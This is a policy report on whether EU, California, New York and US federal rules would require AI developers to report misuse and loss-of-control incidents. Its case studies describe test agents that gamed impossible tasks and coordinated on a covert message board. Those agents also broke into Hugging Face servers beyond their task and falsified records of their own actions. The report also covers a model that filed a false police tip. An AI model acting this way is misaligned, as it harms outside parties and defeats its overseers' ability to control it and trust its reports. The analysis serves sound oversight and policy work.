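Companies may comply anyway. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The government is also a valuable customer. A developer that concealed an incident would therefore take a risk even if it broke no reporting law, though the size of that risk would depend on how officials reacted.

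Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why "immediately" is hard to apply. A test model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery, as the EU's and California's do, would not count that time. A deadline that ran from the event would penalize developers for incidents they had no reason to suspect, but it would also give them a strong reason to monitor their models better.

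### The task force's reporting process

At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and another vice chair, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

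Including jailbreaks matters for misuse because people who bypass a model's safeguards often want something the developer has forbidden. If the final system covers jailbreaks, the government could learn about an attempted attack before anyone is harmed, which neither the EU's rules nor California's require. But jailbreaks range from a student getting a model to swear to a group seeking help with a weapon. Collecting all of them would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, so Michael will need some kind of threshold. The system could also miss misuse that needs no jailbreak, such as a dangerous request that the safeguards fail to recognise.

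The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Its three subjects are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The first two cover the main kinds of feared misuse. Participants at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with companies in mid-November, and the task force had advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. Emergent is a software company and its account muddles some dates, so it is weak evidence for anything more specific.

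Congress may eventually replace these arrangements with binding ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals: the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, the only bipartisan proposal of the three, would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Unlike the draft Great American AI Act, none of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting rules could stay in force.

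### Control incidents and near misses

On October 16, the day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed US guidance so far. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting, handling and reporting incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

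The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. As Hoefer observes, the visa applications seem to fit because the model was told to work in a practice environment and went outside it.

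A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent in a closed test finds an unguarded connection to the internet. The event is a near miss if monitoring software stops the agent as it tries to connect, but a control incident if the agent connects and sends a message to a stranger, even if the stranger never opens the message. The guidance sets up channels for sharing information about both kinds of event with the three agencies.

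This threshold is much lower than that of any law on AI incidents. Hoefer argues that collecting such cases would let officials see which controls fail repeatedly and which catch the failure in time. However, the agencies left a common system for scoring severity to future work and told companies to set their own criteria, so two companies could watch agents do the same thing and disagree about whether it was significant.

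In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, while in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. An agent may also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

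### Why misuse falls largely outside the federal guidance

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If criminals run an agent and order it to attack a hospital, the agent is following its operator's instructions. If they take over someone else's agent by hiding commands in a web page, an adversary has directed it. Neither attack is primarily a control incident under the guidance, no matter how many people it harms. The definition also excludes the case of a biology student who asks a model for advice on a weapon, because the model is only answering questions.

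Mixed cases are harder to classify. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal files from one company, and the agent also attacks a second company without being told to. The second attack might count as uninstructed. Under the guidance, it would then be a control incident, but the theft the criminal ordered would not.

The guidance excludes misuse for good reasons. It covers training and testing, when a model usually has no outside customers. Misuse and uninstructed behaviour also need different remedies, because blocking a user's account does not stop an agent that is acting without instructions. Still, the most precise federal definitions cover loss of control, and there are none as precise for misuse. A company could follow all ten practices without reporting a customer's failed attempt to build a weapon.

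NIST draws the line differently in its wider work. In May, more than 400 people took part in its workshop on managing AI incidents. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harms from misuse as well as malfunctions and unintended actions. It lists as future work updating NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users should each do. Federal guidance may therefore cover misuse later.

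### The victims' duty under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires organisations that suffer cyberattacks to report them to CISA. It gives no special role to the company whose software the attacker used. Congress passed the act in 2022, after attacks on a fuel pipeline and other essential services but before ChatGPT was released.

CIRCIA applies to organisations in critical infrastructure sectors such as energy, water, healthcare, finance and communications. A covered organisation must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Under CISA's proposed rule, an incident can be substantial even if nobody is killed or injured, for instance if it seriously disrupts the organisation's business or the safety of its operations.

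CISA estimated that its reporting requirements would cover about 316,000 organisations, compared with the handful of companies that train frontier models. Large AI developers would probably be included as part of the information technology sector, but they would report attacks on their own systems, not attacks their customers carried out on others.

CIRCIA requires victims to describe the attacker's methods and the weaknesses involved, but not to say whether the attacker used AI. A report might still mention signs of an AI agent, but victims often can't tell, and those that suspect AI would seldom know which model was responsible. CIRCIA could therefore give the government a good count of serious attacks on infrastructure without showing how many involved AI. Adding a question about AI to the form would take little effort, though many answers would be guesses.

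These duties do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, and many companies objected that it would cover too many organisations and incidents. The agency missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. An undated guide from Tech Jack Solutions, a cybersecurity website, still describes the 72-hour and 24-hour limits as proposed. Once the rule is in force, CISA can demand information from an organisation that ignores it, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. The law does not set an automatic fine for reporting late.

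### The federal and EU rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Does misuse without casualties count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days for Code signatories; "without undue delay" for others | Yes, if it causes another listed harm, such as serious property damage; failed attempts do not count |
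| Task force demand, October 2026 | AI companies, with no legal penalty | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Probably, since the planned system covers hacks and jailbreaks |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, voluntarily | Control incident or near miss | None that is binding | No, if a person directed the action |
| CIRCIA, once its final rule is in force | Victims in critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Yes for cyberattacks, with or without AI |

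## Which attacks the thresholds would catch and which they would miss

The reporting thresholds had their first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. The break-in was a loss of control, but the legal conditions at issue also apply to attacks that people direct. Human attackers were behind two other real cases, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and the theft from Binance. Three hypothetical cases cover situations with no known public example: a biological plot that a developer interrupts, an outbreak that investigators link to a model a year later, and a cyberattack that uses an open-weight model.

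Some of the rules were not in force when the real events happened. The comparison below assumes that they all were, and that each model is large enough for the laws to cover.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. It reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities, and intended to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

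Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On July 8 one agent left a message in a system that OpenAI used to supply software to its agents, where others could find it. The system became a message board, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files and to divide up the work of cheating.

Within hours, agents on the board found a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They kept going because they concluded that the scoring software would also check how they got the answers. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents gained control of some of the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's scoring software did not check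 how agents got their answers, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's result.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records investigators examined contained false entries, all small.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but no data belonging to OpenAI's customers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road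 ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

The METR investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, because the investigators agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis and could remove non-public information from their report.

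### Whether OpenAI had to report it

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out:

- Theft or alteration of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody was hurt.
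- Harm from a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property loss. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the known damage was nowhere near that scale.
- Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.

The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is less clear. KQED reports that the law excludes the sort of safety test OpenAI was running, but the text that AGORA reproduces excludes only deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so an agent that falsified its records was arguably outside the exclusion.

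To meet the law's threshold, the model must also use deception against its developer to get around the developer's "controls or monitoring". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. A lawyer could argue that a scorer is part of a test and does not monitor anything. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", which supports a finding of increased risk, but it also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make such behaviour over 100 times less common.

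Snow's verdict is probably right, but it is less obvious than it seemed when he gave it in August, 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did not require proof of increased catastrophic risk for this kind of incident, so under that draft OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The state considered the hack serious enough for a lawsuit, but its own law had not required OpenAI to report it.

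New York would probably reach the same result as California. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that New York and Illinois use essentially California's definition and that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met it.

OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required a report at all, because the break-in did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The private data taken from Hugging Face might support an argument that the break-in breached data protection rights, depending on what the data contained. Another reason for doubt is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which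 was available to customers, played a smaller part.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. It requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, its first report was due by July 25.

No US federal rule required a report in July, and reporting is voluntary under the guidance that federal agencies published in October. The break-in would be a clear control incident under that guidance, because agents took significant actions that nobody had ordered and got past the limits on their task.

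### The espionage campaign and the Binance theft

The espionage campaign would not have been reportable in California. Nobody stole Claude's weights or lost control of the model. Claude exaggerated its findings to the attackers, but the law covers only deception of the developer. The remaining category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. People approved the main steps of each operation, and there is no public evidence of losses near the $1 billion threshold. The losses would also be hard to value, because a company whose secrets are copied still has them. New York's definition has the same gaps.

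Anthropic has signed the Code, so in the EU it would probably have had to report the campaign as a serious cybersecurity breach. The campaign is less certain to meet the AI Act's own definition, unless the attackers took personal data or seriously harmed property. In the United States, the White House task force demands disclosure of incidents involving a company's models, which would include the campaign. The federal guidance on control incidents would not cover it, because the attackers directed the model.

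The Binance theft easily exceeded California's financial threshold, even without counting the money that was later frozen. Cryptocurrency probably counts as property, and a theft lasting about four hours looks like a single incident. But the law also covers a theft only if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight and materially contributed to the loss. People planned and ran this theft, and the only AI known to be involved was Binance's internal tool, which they used in one step. On the known facts, no developer would have had to report the theft in California or New York.

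That could change if the thieves had given the tool a general instruction and left it to find the wallet developers' computers, take control of them and move the money. The developer of the underlying model might then have a duty to report a multibillion-dollar theft, and its lawyers would have to decide whether the thieves' first instruction counted as oversight.

The EU's rule might cover the actual theft, because it includes serious harm to property that an AI system causes indirectly, and the tool's one step may have been essential. The duty to report would fall on the developer of a covered general-purpose model, and only if it learned that its model was probably involved. Under CIRCIA, the federal law on cyberattacks, any duty would fall on Binance as the victim, if the final rule covers the exchange.

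### Three hypothetical attacks

In the first hypothetical case, a developer notices that three customers are seeking help with a biological weapon. Staff review the conversations, conclude that the customers are serious and close their accounts. Because nobody has been hurt, this is not a critical safety incident under California or New York law, or a serious incident under EU law. California's 24-hour rule does not apply either. The task force's demand might apply, because the reporting system it plans would include attempts to bypass safeguards.

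After the developer closes their accounts, the customers still have whatever they learned and can continue the plot with another company's model or an open-weight one. The police could visit them, and a DNA supplier could refuse their orders, but only if the developer chooses to tell someone. Such a report is probably the most valuable one that current laws do not require.

The second case is an outbreak that kills 60 people in early 2027. Doctors assume it is natural. A year later, police searching a suspect's computer find long conversations in which a model gave expert advice on producing and releasing the pathogen. The death toll exceeds California's and New York's thresholds, and the model's developer must report the event in both states if the advice materially contributed to the deaths and was not publicly available in a similar form. The EU's rule would apply even if only one person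 had died.

The deadlines start when the developer discovers the model's role, so the year's delay before that would not put it in breach. If the police gave the developer convincing evidence on March 1, 2028, New York's report would be due on March 4, the EU's on March 11 and California's on March 16. These reports could help investigators find accomplices and help other developers look for similar customers, but they would come far too late to help contain the outbreak.

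Whether a report is required also depends on when people learn of the link. Suppose the police had found the conversations after 20 deaths, with no other serious injuries. The EU would require a report, but under the natural reading of California's law, none would be due until more than 50 people had been killed or seriously injured. In a fast-growing epidemic, a delay of days could matter a great deal.

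In the third case, a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to run a self-spreading attack program. The criminal releases the program and leaves it alone, and it destroys $2 billion of equipment and data at companies in America and Europe. A similar attack is plausible, because in June 2026 University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a self-spreading program that ran on publicly available models (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

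The attack fits California's definition of a catastrophe more clearly than either real case with human attackers. The losses exceed $1 billion, they come from one release, and no person supervises the model. But the developer can't see what happens on the criminal's computer, so it may never discover that it has something to report. If training the model took less computation than California's threshold, the law encourages the developer to report the attack but doesn't require it. Members of the public can also report the attack, but victims, internet providers and security companies don't have to.

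Matias and Zhang propose extending reporting to the whole supply chain, including companies that host models or build products with them. That would help when an attacker rents computing power from a cloud company, but less when the attacker owns the computer. In that case, the victims are the most likely to report the attack, and CIRCIA will require those in critical infrastructure to do so once its final rule takes effect.

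### The verdicts compared

In this table, "official" marks a public authority's statement or action, and "reading" marks an interpretation of the rule's text. The federal column combines a demand without legal penalties, voluntary guidance, and a law whose final rule has not been issued.

| Case | California | New York | European Union | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Not reportable (official) | Not reportable (reading) | AI Office is investigating (official); probably reportable under the Code (reading) | Control incident, voluntary to report (reading) |
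| Espionage campaign | Not reportable (reading) | Not reportable (reading) | Probably reportable under the Code (reading) | Within the task force's demand, but not a control incident (reading) |
| Binance theft | Not reportable on the known facts (reading) | Not reportable on the known facts (reading) | Possibly reportable, if a covered model contributed (reading) | Possibly within the task force's demand; Binance might have to report under CIRCIA (reading) |
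| Biological plot, accounts closed | Not reportable (reading) | Not reportable (reading) | Not reportable (reading) | Possibly within the task force's demand (reading) |
| Outbreak with 60 deaths, link found a year later | Reportable if the model's help qualifies, 15 days after discovery (reading) | Same, but within 72 hours (reading) | Reportable within 10 days of awareness (reading) | Within the task force's demand (reading) |
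| $2 billion attack with an open-weight model | Reportable if the developer finds out (reading) | Reportable if the developer finds out (reading) | Reportable if the developer finds out (reading) | Victims in critical infrastructure report under CIRCIA (reading) |

California and New York would require a report in only two of the six cases. In one, the report would come a year late, and in the other, the developer might never know it had to report. Lowering the death or dollar thresholds would change few of these results. The plot harmed nobody, so no harm-based threshold could cover it, and the Binance theft was already above the financial threshold.

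### The case for high thresholds

With a high threshold, companies know that reports are for emergencies. Cal OES must review every report developers file, so trivial reports take time away from serious ones. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every security incident at an AI company. Large companies constantly deal with minor security problems, few of which have anything to do with a catastrophe.

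Reporting can also slow a company's response, because in the first days after an incident the engineers who could explain it to officials are the same people who need to stop it. A smaller developer with few lawyers would find reporting harder than OpenAI or Google. Each report may also describe a weakness that has not been fixed, so a larger collection of reports is a more attractive target for spies.

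Supporters of high thresholds can add that companies already share less serious information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes formal incident reports from informal briefings in which a developer tells officials about a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its own adversarial tests. A company may speak more freely there than in a formal report that a regulator could use against it.

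These are good arguments against requiring a report of every fault, but weaker ones for the thresholds California chose. A count of deaths is a clear test, but whether the thresholds cover the Binance and espionage cases depends on whether a person supervised the model and how much the model contributed, which are much less clear. A company could take longer to answer those questions than to write the report.

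When there are very few reports, it is also hard to check compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that receives no reports in a year can't tell whether there were no incidents or nobody reported them.

### The case for covering near misses and internal use

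Voluntary disclosure has been slow and uneven. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when a newspaper asked.

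Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was strong but that his work on it was not finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, because SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. In September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind New York's and Illinois's laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot", according to Wiener's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*. None of their three laws clearly requires a company to report such behaviour.

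OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards." That phrase commits OpenAI to very little on incident reporting. Still, the request makes it harder to argue that a wider law would be too burdensome, because OpenAI is one of the largest companies it would cover.

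Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, concern which events mandatory reporting should cover. One would include near misses, and the other would include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The remaining five deal with matters such as independent investigations, preserving data and protecting companies that report early. Kara argues that the public learned of the recent incidents only because companies, victims, researchers and government evaluators chose to disclose them.

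Internal use matters because companies run their strongest models themselves before anyone else can. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period lasts weeks or months, and that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. California's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't exclude internal use, and the state's reporting form includes a question about it. In practice, though, the harm requirements exclude most internal events. The two recommendations therefore depend on each other, because extending a law to internal testing achieves little if a report is still due only after someone has died.

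In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's team saw forbidden internet access in late May. A near-miss rule with a 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to the state by mid-June, almost a month before the attack. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. But someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the event was reportable, and that person might have told the leaders who later restarted the tests without understanding the problem. The team might also have failed to recognise what it had seen, in which case the rule would have made no difference.

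### Whether a near-miss rule would flood officials with reports

Near misses greatly outnumber disasters, so a badly written rule could send officials more reports than they can handle. The number of reports depends mainly on the stage at which a suspicious event becomes reportable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's users have a billion conversations a week and its software flags 10,000 of them as possible help with a weapon or cyberattack. Staff review those 10,000 and close the accounts in 100 cases. In two of those cases, they find a credible attempt to cause mass casualties.

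| Stage at which a report is due | Reports a week | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a conversation | 10,000 | 520,000 |
| Staff close the account | 100 | 5,200 |
| Staff find a credible attempt to cause mass casualties | 2 | 104 |

Officials could carefully read 104 reports a year, but not 520,000. Nearly all of the 520,000 would concern students, novelists and security professionals who had done nothing wrong, and sending their conversations to the government would also seriously invade their privacy.

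A rule could therefore require a report only when a person at the company has reviewed the evidence and has good reason to believe that one of two things happened, whether or not it caused harm. The first is that a user took concrete steps towards a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The second is that a model, without being instructed to, got outside the limits its operator had set and gained access to an outside system or the internet.

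This rule would cover the interrupted biological plot, the Hugging Face break-in and the internet access that came before it. It would probably cover the espionage campaign, whose targets included financial and chemical companies. It would not help with the open-weight attack, and it would cover the Binance theft only if a developer had noticed its model's role. It would not require developers to report a biology student who asked an alarming question for an essay.

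The number of loss-of-control reports would probably be manageable too. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports about its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Anthropic and Meta have also published several incidents. These figures suggest dozens of reports a year across the industry, but companies chose which events to disclose, so the true number could be much higher. The rule should also treat events with a common cause as one incident, because otherwise the message board alone might have produced 1,200 reports.

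If review by staff triggered reporting, a company could avoid reporting by reviewing fewer conversations. Regulators could discourage this by also requiring quarterly totals for each stage, without users' names or conversations. These totals would show a sudden fall in the share of flagged conversations that staff review. California could collect them alongside the quarterly summaries that large developers already have to send.

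A mandatory rule doesn't have to cover everything worth knowing, because less serious or more doubtful events could go to a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim discuss combining mandatory thresholds with such channels. GovAI's proposal to test legal protection for early and candid reports would matter most for voluntary reporting, since a company that volunteers information has the most to lose if officials use it in court. Officials would still need a way to sort the reports they receive. Singer and colleagues list how to handle incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

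### Dangerous capabilities as a trigger

A developer may learn something alarming before any incident or near miss. For example, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. No one had misused the model, and it had not escaped, but officials responsible for hospitals and power grids had good reason to want to know, especially since open-weight models might have similar abilities within months.

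Existing rules cover part of this. The EU's Code requires a report to the AI Office before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk. In California, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A model used only inside the company may be dangerous for weeks before either California document is due. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that several members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed among themselves to share information about "capabilities of concern", but it found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

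A duty to notify officials promptly of such findings would produce few notices, because a handful of companies train frontier models and each finds a major new capability only occasionally. It would also work for open-weight models if developers had to give notice before publishing the weights, since they have no control afterward. Early notice would give potential victims some time to prepare, though it would not reveal later attacks.

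The main difficulty is that developers run the tests and set the levels that count as dangerous. A company that had to notify the government of every worrying result might run fewer tests, or set its levels so high that no model reached them. Requiring certain tests would reduce that temptation, but written biology tests are a poor measure of what people can do in a laboratory, and a cyber test without defenders can overstate what a model could do to a real company. A notice based on such a test should prompt officials to ask questions and prepare, but it would be weak grounds for a penalty or a ban.

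Capability notices should also be separate from incident reports. If officials file both together, they could mistake a high test score for an attack, or overlook an attack among the test scores. An incident report requires someone to find out who was harmed and stop the harm. A capability notice gives officials time to warn hospitals, check DNA screening or ask a developer to delay a release, but only if it arrives before an incident.

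## How misuse is detected, traced to a model and reported

A reporting threshold only matters if someone notices the misuse, traces it to a particular model and reports it to an agency that can act. Different organisations hold the evidence for each step, and any of them may delete, misread or withhold it.

### From a flagged conversation to a case

Developers run software that looks for signs of misuse and passes suspicious conversations to staff. When it flags a customer who asked a model for help breaking into a regional water company, the developer may be the only organisation that knows anything is wrong. It can read the conversation and look up the account, but it can't see whether the customer went on to attack anyone.

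The volume of material makes misuse difficult to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review them, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The review found the four break-ins the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. Anthropic was searching records of tests and internal work, but serious misuse by customers is also rare, so a filter sensitive enough to catch most of it will flag many innocent people.

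Staff then have to judge what the customer intends. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous pathogen. Most people who write grant applications are scientists who expect others to read their plans, so reporting an applicant to the police on that evidence alone could badly harm an innocent person. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that companies are in an uncomfortable position because they make such judgements without democratic oversight.

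If staff decide a customer is dangerous, the developer can close the account, but it often has no duty to tell anyone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic banned accounts, improved its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies "where appropriate," which it decided for itself.

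Information can also fail to reach the people in a company who decide whether the law requires a report, because they aren't usually the staff who read conversations. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has set thresholds for escalating an incident, and its safety, legal and policy teams coordinate their response. In 2025, the institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Even a company with a plan can fail to use what it knows, as OpenAI did with the early warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

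### Filing a report and acting on it

If the customer does attack the water company, the developer has to decide whether the attack meets a legal threshold. The water company knows what broke and what it cost, and hospitals know who was hurt, but the developer may know neither, so it may be tempted to wait until everything is clear. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, after its late notice to Australia about the Medicare breach, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

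Unclear definitions make it harder to decide whether to report an incident. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed CIRCIA.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let developers decide whether to report an event without knowing how much harm it had caused. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" containing claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If the developer had claimed that its safeguards stop the model from helping to attack infrastructure, the first conversation in which the model gave such help would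 be an incident, even if no harm resulted. A developer could get around this rule by making its claims vague, so someone would have to check them before release.

Once a report arrives, officials have to get the right parts of it to the people who can use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats this as a main purpose of reporting channels. The water company could change its passwords, other utilities could look for the same intruder, and the police could look for the customer. An emergency office with no AI specialists may not know what each of them needs.

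The federal government employs specialists at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department division that tests AI models. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that they have also begun to answer informally to a White House office, which raises concerns about their independence. They might find it harder to publish an assessment that embarrassed a company working closely with the White House.

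### Three clocks

Hoefer distinguishes between when an incident occurs, when the developer discovers it, and when the developer notifies those affected, using the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police as an example.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7.

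The tip went undiscovered for 72 days, and the police did not get a call about it for another nine. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought that call forward by only six days, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by more than two months. The police had the tip the whole time, but it went to spam and never reached detectives, and nothing in its wording showed that a model had written it.

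| Event in 2026 | Occurred | Developer discovered it | Developer notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |
| OpenAI agents take over Hugging Face servers | July 11 | July 20 | By July 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system during a test | January | August | By September 9 |

OpenAI made its discovery much faster than Anthropic made its two, with help from Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion and announced it. Anthropic found the January break-in almost by accident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the model had internet access, and staff came across that set while gathering records for an outside review by METR. They could find the break-in only because Anthropic still had the transcripts seven months later.

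All three cases involved loss of control, but the same reporting deadlines apply to misuse. Legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so a strict deadline without a duty to monitor gives the company some reason not to look hard for incidents.

### Tracing a cyberattack to a model

The victim of a cyberattack can often detect the intrusion but not identify the model behind it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face disclosed a breach and stated that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI came forward five days later, which a criminal would have had no reason to do.

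To trace misuse fully, investigators have to connect the intrusion to a model, the model to an account, and the account to a person. The water company's logs might show that a rented server sent a certain command at 2:14 a.m., and the developer's records might show that its model wrote the same command a few seconds earlier. Neither record proves much alone, and nobody can match them until the company or the developer shares its records. Even if the records match, the account may belong to a customer whose login the attacker stole.

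A sophisticated attack used to suggest a well-funded group, often one backed by a government. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is responsible, because AI models give lone criminals similar abilities.

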